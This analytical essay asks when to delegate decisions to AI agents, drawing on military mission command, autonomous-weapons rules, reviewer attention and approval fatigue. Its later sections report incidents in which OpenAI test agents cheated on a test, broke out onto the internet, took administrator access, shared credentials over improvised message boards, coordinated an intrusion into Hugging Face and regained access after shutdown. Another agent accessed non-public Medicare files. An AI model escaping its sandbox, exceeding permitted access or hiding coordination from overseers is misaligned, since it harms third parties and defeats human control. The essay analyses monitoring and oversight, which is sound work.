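Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of agents as a hobby, thinks mission command suits AI agents well. He wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates by testing them on real missions, telling them the commander's intent, and letting them carry on when nobody can reach them. Part of his case concerns machines cut off from their commanders, and a company's agent rarely is. But there is a good argument for delegation even when the connection works.

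A principal who cannot understand the log decides almost as blindly as Moltke did, whatever the cause. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent that chooses its sources also determines what information the commander has to reason with. Friction also persists. Agents send work to the wrong place, tools hang, and 17% of the interruptions Anthropic studied happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

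AI agents' plans don't last much better than military plans did in Moltke's day. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, in sessions where agents stated a plan, the agents abandoned an average of 28% of its steps. Sessions that strayed further from the plan were no more likely to end with the developer changing or removing the agent's code. The agents wrote the plans themselves, and later code changes are a crude measure of quality, but the finding suggests that an owner would gain little by insisting on every step of a plan. This supports leaving the method to the agent.

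Delegation worked for Fransecky because he had information that Moltke lacked. The fog-and-friction rationale therefore does not support leaving more of every kind of decision to an AI agent. When the missing information is the principal's unstated wish, more delegation moves the decision away from the person who knows. When someone has fed the agent false data, the agent is the one who is misinformed. When the principal has not read the log, the principal does not know whether to trust the agent's work and cannot sensibly leave that judgment to the same agent.

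These problems need other remedies. Baum and colleagues propose that the principal set out rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, let the agent work, then inspect the results and revise the rules. For misleading summaries, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the software could mark any claim of success that no logged action checked. False inputs require verifying where a message or data came from.

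None of this requires approving every step, which Baum and colleagues think would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Their proposal is similar in form to mission command but depends more on looking at the results. Even military mission command depends on seeing results to some extent. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes detailed information flowing up from the field while brief statements of intent flow down. An owner who is unsure whether the shop's payments work should make that test purchase before giving the agent any more authority.

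## Where are machines still cut off from their commanders?

The fog-and-friction rationale fits machines that lose touch with their commanders much better than it fits an agent on a company network. Jammers can cut a drone's radio link mid-flight, seawater blocks most radio signals to a submerged vehicle, and a signal from Earth takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. These are the best cases for the view that the rationale carries over to machines in full.

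A small attack drone usually sends video to a pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out both signals, often just as the drone gets close to its target. All four conditions behind the classic argument then hold: the target moves, the pilot's last picture goes out of date, waiting loses the chance to attack, and only the drone's camera still has a view of the ground. The drone's designers have to choose beforehand whether it should land, fly home or finish the attack by itself.

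Militaries can also try to preserve the link. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. A cut link is therefore a good reason to delegate decisions to the machine only when restoring the link would be harder than operating without it.

Underwater, radio fades within metres. Sound travels much further, but it is slow and carries little data, so a survey vehicle may work alone for hours and then surface to report by satellite. A military vehicle may give away its position by surfacing or transmitting, so its commander may prefer silence. A vehicle following a submarine needs more discretion than one surveying the seabed, because the submarine can turn at any moment while the seabed barely changes.

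### A rover's day on Mars

Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover in real time. When Mars is at its farthest, a picture of a ledge ahead would take 22 minutes to reach Earth, and the order to stop would take another 22 minutes to reach the rover.

NASA's engineers therefore usually plan a whole Martian day in advance. They study the latest pictures, choose where the rover should go and what it should examine, and send it a list of commands. They also set limits, such as areas to avoid, the steepest tilt allowed and the time by which a drive must end.

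The rover handles some details alone. On an automatic drive, it photographs the ground ahead, maps the rocks and slopes, and picks a path around them. It can also choose a rock to examine with its laser before anyone on Earth has seen the rock. If it reaches one of its limits or detects a fault, it stops and waits.

Contact returns when an orbiter passes overhead and relays the day's pictures and measurements. The engineers check where the rover ended up, which may be a few metres from where it started, and write the next day's commands.

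NASA's control of its Mars rovers is closer to detailed command than to mission command, despite the communication delay. Mars has no enemy, its rocks don't move, and a rover that stops loses only working time. The longest gap in commands comes about every two years, when the Sun passes between Earth and Mars and NASA sends no commands for roughly two weeks. NASA keeps the rovers parked during that time and limits them to simple work, such as recording the weather.

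A spacecraft cannot pause during landing to wait for instructions. The descent takes about seven minutes, often less than the signal delay, so the Perseverance rover's landing system had to pick a safe spot by itself in 2021. It used a hazard map that engineers had loaded beforehand.

### Meaningful human command

A machine that stops in a war can lose far more than working time. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad, Austin Wyatt and Hussein Abbass propose that armies use mission command for such machines. Under their proposal, the commander sets the acceptable risk and remains accountable for the result, and the machine may pass parts of its task to other machines.

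A fictional story illustrates the proposal. A soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, so the commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above the agreed limit. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

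On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so it makes the change without asking and reports it. Then it meets a fallen tree. The detour would add 7%, so it messages the commander, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. When it is partway round, the message gets through, the commander approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the hospital alive.

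This is a clear case of the classic argument, since losing contact gives the vehicle more authority. The decision is easy to agree with, because a vehicle that waited by the tree might have let the soldier die to keep within a 5% limit that the commander had set without knowing about the tree.

But the commander could have prevented the problem with one more sentence, such as "If you cannot reach me, take any covered detour that adds less than 15%." The vehicle would then have used authority a person had given it instead of working out for itself which limits it could relax. The approval is also weak evidence that the vehicle was right, because it came when the detour was half over and nothing had gone wrong. If a soldier had died on the detour, the commander might have judged the same decision differently.

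Hepworth and colleagues also use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command a machine could meet.

| Principle | Bunker (2020) | *Meaningful Human Command* |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
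| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

"Functional confidence" is the paper's term for a commander's one-way reliance on a machine within tested limits. Disciplined initiative means acting independently within the commander's intent.

The four improved marks need better support than a story, since a fictional vehicle interprets its orders as well as it is written to. The story shows what meeting the principles would look like, but field trials would have to show whether a real vehicle would weigh concealment against a soldier's life as sensibly. The "yes" for risk acceptance is also generous, because a machine can calculate a risk, but the commander accepts it and the soldier bears it.

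### The case for human control

The proposal is a response to "meaningful human control", a phrase from the international debate over autonomous weapons. A growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The phrase has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues take it to mean that an operator directly oversees a machine and can intervene.

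They object that this amounts to micromanagement and wastes the machine's ability to act alone. It needs a steady link, which an enemy can attack, and it slows decisions. They also think it misdescribes responsibility, which armies assign through the chain of command. Somebody always decides to send the machine, so they see no gap in accountability when it acts alone.

Supporters of human control have a good answer to the charge of micromanagement: much of that control does not depend on a live link. *Meaningful Human Command* lists four elements that definitions of human control tend to share: trained and well-informed operators, a real chance to intervene, a predictable and well-tested machine, and clear accountability. Jamming removes the chance to intervene and cuts off fresh information, but the training, testing and accountability are in place before launch and remain if the link is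 lost. Even Hepworth and colleagues accept that human control need not mean steering by remote control.

Supporters can also say that an inquiry can identify the officer responsible for launching a drone, but this doesn't prevent harm to the people it hits by mistake. If nobody can intervene, supporters would limit the machine to tasks where a mistake is tolerable, or not send it. This will sometimes lead to a lost battle or a death, and Hepworth and colleagues are right that an enemy will exploit any machine that depends on a constant link.

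Both sides want people to set limits before a mission, but they differ over what a machine should do when it reaches a limit and cannot contact anyone. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is compatible with both positions.

### What US rules require when contact fails

The US Department of Defense's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected.

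The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if they lost contact. The 2023 version drops this rule and has no other rule specifically for lost communications.

Much of the old rule probably survives in another form. A semi-autonomous weapon that began choosing targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that any weapon with an autonomous mode now needs review. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

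A broader rule requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming prevents that input, the weapon must end the engagement.

Within those limits, an approved autonomous weapon may continue attacking without a communications link. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that US policy requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the weapon can then operate autonomously. Commanders delegate before launch, and losing contact does not extend that delegation.

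The directive is less clear about defensive weapons that an operator supervises, some of which need no senior review. The 2012 version required people to be at the same site as such a weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. Scharre points out that the 2023 version removes this requirement, so the supervisor may now depend entirely on a network. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even when it fails, and the glossary includes jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. This suggests that a weapon nobody can stop once it is jammed is not exempt from senior review, but the directive does not state this. Human Rights Watch (2023) treats this list of causes as an admission of the weaknesses and risks of autonomous weapons.

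Under the classic argument, a subordinate would gain authority when contact is lost, but the US rules keep a weapon's authority fixed or end it. The difference makes sense because if a weapon's limits loosened whenever it lost contact, an enemy could loosen them by jamming it. An enemy can also exploit a weapon that stops when jammed, but for a weapon, failing to strike a target usually does less harm than attacking the wrong people.

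An ambulance may do more harm by stopping than by continuing. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not have required the vehicle in the story to wait by the tree. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, and therefore many software agents.

These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. *DoW Issuances*, the official list from the renamed Department of War, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August.

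Militaries face pressures for more autonomy besides lost contact. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The guidance cites the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI as reasons US forces may need fully autonomous systems. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

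### Supervising several machines

When nobody can intervene, safety depends heavily on testing the machine beforehand. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* gives reasons to doubt how much those tests can show. It reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken. For example, an agent that keeps a memory of its work may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has changed its software. The authors think testing can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent will work safely on a limited mission under constraints that software enforces while the agent runs. This favours tight limits on machines that their commanders won't be able to reach.

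An operator who has to supervise many agents may not be in control of them, even with a working link. Agents are opaque, they adapt, and they hand work to one another. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, this makes them harder for operators to predict, leaves less time to intervene and adds to what operators must supervise.

The paper does not assess how well people can supervise these systems. That would take experiments with human operators, using agents that behave consistently enough for the operators to learn when to rely on them. Until someone runs such experiments, a commander has little basis for choosing between two vehicles per supervisor and twenty. This difficulty doesn't arise in the ambulance story because it has only one vehicle. If ten came out of the same dead zone together, their commander would have to judge ten detours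 at once, all already under way.

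## Is human attention now the scarce resource?

At a company whose employees each run many AI agents, human attention seems scarce, because the agents produce far more than anyone could read. How much this shortage matters is less clear, and not everyone faces it. For example, the owner of an online shop with one agent can look over one repair in half an hour.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company's Anthropic Institute published on 16 October 2026. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic. The study used employment records, data on staff use of the company's Claude models, productivity measures, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

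### What Anthropic measured

By August 2026, agents that employees were directing in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research departments, the ratio was 19 to one. Agents' hours had first overtaken people's in March, but according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the March total also included autonomous agents, which the August figure leaves out. The two figures therefore cannot show how fast agents' hours grew, although some press accounts present the August figure as the next step after March.

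In interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The 80% is a share of elapsed time, which is a poor measure of how busy people are. Suppose an agent works for three hours, asks a question at six in the evening and gets an answer at nine the next morning. If the overnight hours count, the agent has spent 83% of the session waiting, although nobody was overloaded. The 80% may include many hours when people had gone home.

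An idle agent may not matter much. A washing machine is idle for most of the week, and few households would hire someone to keep it in constant use. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

Removing the person doesn't keep an agent's model busy either. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which agents, managed by another agent, built 11 features of his phone app one after another. The run took 14.6 hours, and the model was working for only 26% of that time. His log also includes time spent running tests, building the app and waiting for the next message. After he made a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. This was one developer's project, and he measured something different from what Anthropic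 measured, but it suggests that some delays have little to do with human attention.

The time needed to read the agents' output is better evidence of a shortage. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Financial Express puts the figure for engineering and research employees at 424 hours a week, more than the 168 hours a week contains. Its figures of 43 hours for finance and accounting and 35 for sales are hard to reconcile with half a working week, unless agents in other non-technical departments produce much less.

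These are calculations from the average amount of text in a session, not records of anyone reading. They overstate how much a supervisor has to read, since nobody needs to read every list of files an agent has opened, but they leave out the extra time it takes to understand the text.

Employees have responded by devoting more of their sessions to managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of automated tasks. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, not hours of human effort, and some of this work may save attention later.

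People were already giving each action less attention. In an earlier staff study, Anthropic (2025) found that Claude Code took about 20 actions between human inputs, up from about 10 six months before.

If agents were getting too little supervision, we might expect their work to suffer. Wilmers and colleagues compared how often someone later deleted AI-written and human-written code, removed it because of a bug or reversed the change. They found no significant difference. This is good evidence against the most alarming view of the attention shortage, but these measures only include mistakes that somebody noticed, and noticing them takes attention. A flaw that lets an intruder copy customer records could go undetected for a year without affecting any of the measures.

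Anthropic is also an unusual company. It makes the agents its staff use, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when the study came out. One employee told the researchers of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. The researchers caution that the rest of the economy cannot copy many of the company's practices, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Clerks at an insurance office who each use an agent twice a day may have plenty of time to check the results.

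McChrystal's task force faced a similar overload, but delegating to officers relieved it more than delegating to AI agents does. When McChrystal left a raid to one of his officers, the officer thought about it in his place. An employee who starts a sixth agent adds no human attention and has to spread their own over more work.

### Approval fatigue

One way to keep people in charge is to make agents ask before they act, but Mitchell and colleagues explain why this becomes less reliable with use. To approve a step properly, a person has to judge whether it is right, foresee what could go wrong, and remember the plan and what the agent has already done. Few people can keep that up through a long stream of requests, and approval fatigue sets in.

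The person approving is often also the user who wants the job finished. An owner whose payment page is down has a strong reason to click "yes" without being sure the result will be good.

Reliable agents make the problem worse. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia points out that an AI system may work well for months, so its user learns that checking rarely changes the result. When the system fails, people still expect the user to step in and take responsibility for the error.

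Anthropic has reportedly found that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests for permission. A careful reviewer could have the same approval rate, so the figure doesn't prove that users aren't looking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves the other 93%. A reviewer who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but catches only about five of the bad ones and lets 65 through. To tell the two apart, we would have to know which requests they refused.

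The right approval rate also depends on how many of the agent's requests are bad. If only ten of the 1,000 requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and a rate of 93% would mean people were refusing too many.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several better signs of careless review. The reviewer may take less and less time while approving as much as before, spend no longer on a complicated job than on a simple one, or stop asking for more information when the stakes are higher. An employer can also plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them.

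Review times are easy to misread because experienced reviewers get faster as they learn what to look for. They are also easy to fake, since a reviewer who knows the employer is timing them can wait before clicking "approve". Planted errors are a more direct test, but finding them takes some of reviewers' already scarce attention. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge staff performance.

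Users can avoid the stream of requests by letting the agent run and interrupting it when necessary, or by leaving routine approvals to automated checks, but they still have to recognise when something has gone wrong.

### Does oversight make people worse at it?

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave people badly prepared for the work it still leaves to them. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more a system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, so the operator is least ready to intervene when it matters most.

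Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." A developer who leaves the coding to an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing solutions and working out why something failed. The developer needs these skills to judge the agent's code.

The experienced developers in the cited research took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are risky, because agents often drop parts of their plans, and work that has passed its tests can still end up in the wrong place.

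The Prussian royal order of 1858 addressed the skills of subordinates. Bainbridge's irony concerns the skills of superiors, who may forget how to do the work they leave to others. The problem is worse for people who never learned the work, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that those who use agents from the start may never become expert enough to supervise them.

The evidence that oversight itself does this damage is thin. Much of the research the paper cites concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who supervise agents for months. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence about whether they would miss a bug. Other evidence is users' descriptions of the work as stultifying. People plausibly lose skills they don't practise, but the paper does not estimate how quickly a good reviewer of agents gets worse.

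Careless approval could also affect how the agents behave. Developers often train models on human feedback, including signs that users approved of a result. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed. Officers also learn what a tired superior will sign, but every copy of a model could learn this at once through training.

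Fatigue and loss of skill need different remedies, because a break helps a tired reviewer but not one who has forgotten how databases work.

### Would better tools or more people end the shortage?

Better tools can save a lot of attention. An agent that has made forty edits can show them all at once when it finishes, so the reviewer avoids forty separate requests and can more easily see how the edits fit together. Software can also check things that need no judgement, such as whether the agent ran the tests. Mitchell and colleagues favour both but doubt that tools are enough. An explanation helps only a person who can judge it. It may also be wrong, or make people trust a result more than they should.

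Anthropic's employees already build their own tools for watching agents, but they are still short of attention, probably because they use much of the time they save to do more work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. Engineers also submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier. Anthropic may well think the extra work is worthwhile, but it means better tools won't necessarily leave anyone with spare time.

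Some people expect the problem to fade as users get accustomed to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while users of an agent have to authorise actions and keep track of a plan already under way. That makes adapting to agents harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail. Managers learn which of their staff's decisions deserve a second look, and users of agents may learn something similar.

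More people would help with fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, and want reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying job without AI, to keep up their skills.

But no company could afford enough people to read everything. Reading the output of one engineer's agents would take 424 hours a week, enough to occupy almost 11 full-time readers. Selective review needs far fewer people. Suppose a company's agents finish eight repairs an hour and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take four people. If only one repair in eight affects payments, and the company reviews only those, one person could do it in half their time.

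Review also becomes a larger share of the total cost as agents get cheaper. If an agent's repair costs £10 to run and £20 to review, review is two-thirds of the total. If the running cost falls to £1, review is about 95% of the total, though the reviewer does the same work. A manager looking for savings will then look first at the cost of review.

New reviewers also need to know what the principal wants. In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent handles email for the head of a research group. A hired reviewer would not know which results were confidential until the head explained it, and explaining would take up the attention she was already short of. Coordination has already become a larger part of the job at Anthropic, where the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, though part of the increase comes from the company's growth.

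Reviewers also need somewhere to learn their trade. Anthropic still hires juniors, and it has tripled in size in a year, but the junior share of its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. If other companies follow, fewer people will have spent years writing code before they have to supervise agents that write it.

A simpler remedy is to start fewer agents. A company decides how many agents each employee runs, whereas Moltke could not make the reports he received any clearer. If an employee can properly supervise three agents and runs ten, the company has accepted that much of the work will go unchecked. That may be reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

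## What does machine speed change?

Running fewer agents leaves people with less to read, but even one fast agent can do a lot before anyone reads anything. Its speed is a reason to let it make decisions, because stopping to ask slows it down. It is also a reason to set firm limits beforehand, because the agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices.

Suppose the online shop's agent, which takes 20 actions a minute, stops to ask the owner a question and waits five minutes for the answer. It could have taken 100 actions in that time. An agent ten times as fast could have taken 1,000.

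Now suppose the agent misunderstands the task and carries on without asking. If the owner takes five minutes to stop it, the agent will have taken 100 wrong actions, and the faster agent 1,000. Speed therefore increases the work lost by waiting and the wrong actions taken by not waiting by the same factor, so speed alone doesn't determine which is worse. That depends on the task, since a wrongly issued refund loses money and a wrongly sorted photograph does almost no harm.

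The owner can avoid much of this dilemma by setting a limit in advance. For example, the owner could let the agent issue up to £500 of refunds a day without asking. The agent could then work at full speed below the limit, and a misunderstanding about refunds would cost at most £500 a day.

### Calculating exposure

Exposure is the number of actions that agents take between the moment they start going wrong and the moment someone stops them:

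exposure = rate of action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

If 40 agents each take 20 actions a minute, they take 800 actions a minute in total. If nobody notices a problem for ten minutes, they take 8,000. If someone then needs four minutes to decide what to do and one minute to stop the agents, the total reaches 12,000. An instant off switch would prevent only 800 of those actions, while an alarm that sounded after one minute instead of ten would prevent 7,200.

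Exposure doesn't measure harm, since it counts every action and many of the 8,000 may only read files. The formula also assumes that the agents keep going until someone stops them. If they finish on their own after two minutes, exposure is 1,600 actions, however long the owner takes to notice. A cap on actions also limits exposure. If software halts each agent after 50 actions until a person has checked its work, the 40 agents can take at most 2,000 actions, even if nobody looks for a week.

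### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that agents reached the internet on 8 July while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

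Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. On 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, its investigators found evidence that its agents were behind the attack.

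The agents had needed much less time, going from their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Over a two-day weekend, that would average about six a minute. These events omit much of what the agents did, but the figure suggests that the delay in noticing the attack mattered more than any extraordinary pace.

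Some of OpenAI's staff had noticed similar behaviour much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to agents in a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. By 5 July, the agents had overloaded an internal service, and staff discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

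The alarm on 27 June worked, and a decision caused the delay that followed. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

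Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI halted the tests soon after the alarm on 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the family mainly responsible, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI has since set targets for noticing and deciding. Staff should be notified within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alarms, they should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Together, these limits allow an hour, in which the 40 agents in the example could still take 48,000 actions, but which would have been short enough to interrupt a 13-hour intrusion. The rule will also cause some needless pauses. If a false alarm paused those 40 agents for half an hour, they would lose the time to take 24,000 actions.

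OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

### The Medicare portal

Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without anyone knowing. OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament.

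OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines. The model tried to get non-public data from one health agency's website and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and got into non-public files. This happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The team found it in a review of past training and testing that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the email on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it about 36 hours after it arrived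 and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

The government's own systems had missed the breach too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The exposure formula fits this case poorly. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent kept its access, so the 84 days can't be counted as 84 days of further actions. But even if the agent had stopped, the delay in noticing the mistake still mattered, because the agency responsible for fixing the weakness did not know about it, and anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it.

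The extra weeks did not produce a reliable account either. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). In a later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, but still found no access to individual patients' records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

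Both incidents involved experimental models with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They also made news partly because they went unnoticed for so long, so they are a poor guide to how quickly companies usually notice mistakes. But OpenAI had security staff, monitoring tools and records of what its agents did, and it still took days to notice one incident and weeks to notice the other. A small business would probably have had less chance of noticing.

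### Speed, scale and coordination

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them all isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable.

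Machine speed, meaning how quickly each agent acts, is at most part of the problem. A company can limit it by allowing one refund a minute, or by holding each refund for an hour before it goes out. Stock exchanges use comparable rules for fast trading.

Rules set for each agent separately can fail when there are many agents. If each of 40 agents may issue £500 in refunds, together they can lose £20,000, so the owner also needs a total limit. Rare behaviour also becomes likely over many runs. Suppose an agent has one chance in 10,000 of breaking out of its test environment in each run. Over 20,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one breakout is about 86%.

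Copies of a model can make the same bad choice without communicating. OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent took control of the machine hosting its test, and that another agent independently did the same later that night.

Coordination adds a different danger, because when one agent discovers something, the others can use it. An agent looking for help with an impossible task started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Agents shared credentials and techniques, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached goals they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

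Slowing these agents down would have given people more time to react, but it would not have stopped one agent from passing a stolen password to another. To prevent that, a company has to separate its agents so that they share no credentials and cannot leave messages for one another. This separation is hard to enforce. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, and within three days agents had found another way to leave messages.

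Separating agents completely would also prevent useful teamwork, such as one agent writing code while another tests it. OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself and gives some models an official tool for it. An official channel seems a reasonable compromise if people can monitor it and switch it off. However, OpenAI found that agents sometimes used improvised channels even in training.

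Coordination also makes agents harder to stop. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Ending an agent's run is therefore not enough if later agents can continue its work. The time needed to stop an agent has to include finding and removing whatever it left behind.

### Can people correct most mistakes later?

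Most agents are not trying to break out of a test, and their ordinary work may be slow enough, or easy enough to undo, for people to correct mistakes afterwards. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasts 45 seconds, which gives this view some support. At 20 actions a minute, an agent would take 15 actions in that time and then stop by itself. For a shop owner with one agent and a saved copy of every file, correcting mistakes later will usually be enough.

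Even 8,000 unnoticed actions may do little lasting damage. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, which would be 64 of the 8,000, though agents that email customers could take far more irreversible actions.

Some mistakes are easy to undo only if someone catches them early. If an agent prices £40 shoes at £4, the owner can correct the price in seconds. But if 300 customers have already bought a pair, the owner has to cancel their orders or lose £10,800.

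Correcting mistakes also takes attention. Checking the other 7,936 actions at one minute each would take 132 hours. Restoring last night's saved copy is far quicker, but it erases any good work people and agents have done since.

At thirteen hours, the Hugging Face intrusion was slow enough for a person to interrupt, but nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening. An agent that takes one action a minute can take 1,440 between daily checks. An owner who plans to look at the log only in the morning should set limits so that a whole night of mistakes would do no more than acceptable damage.

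## When is delegation justified if attention is scarce?

An owner who has limited the damage that mistakes can do overnight still has to choose which decisions to make personally. A decision is worth referring to a person when that person is likely to prevent more harm than the delay and the use of their time would cause. This test applies to both a general with slow messengers and a shop owner with too many agents, but they should delegate different decisions. The general sees little and answers late, while the owner could see and answer but doesn't have the time.

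### The referral rule

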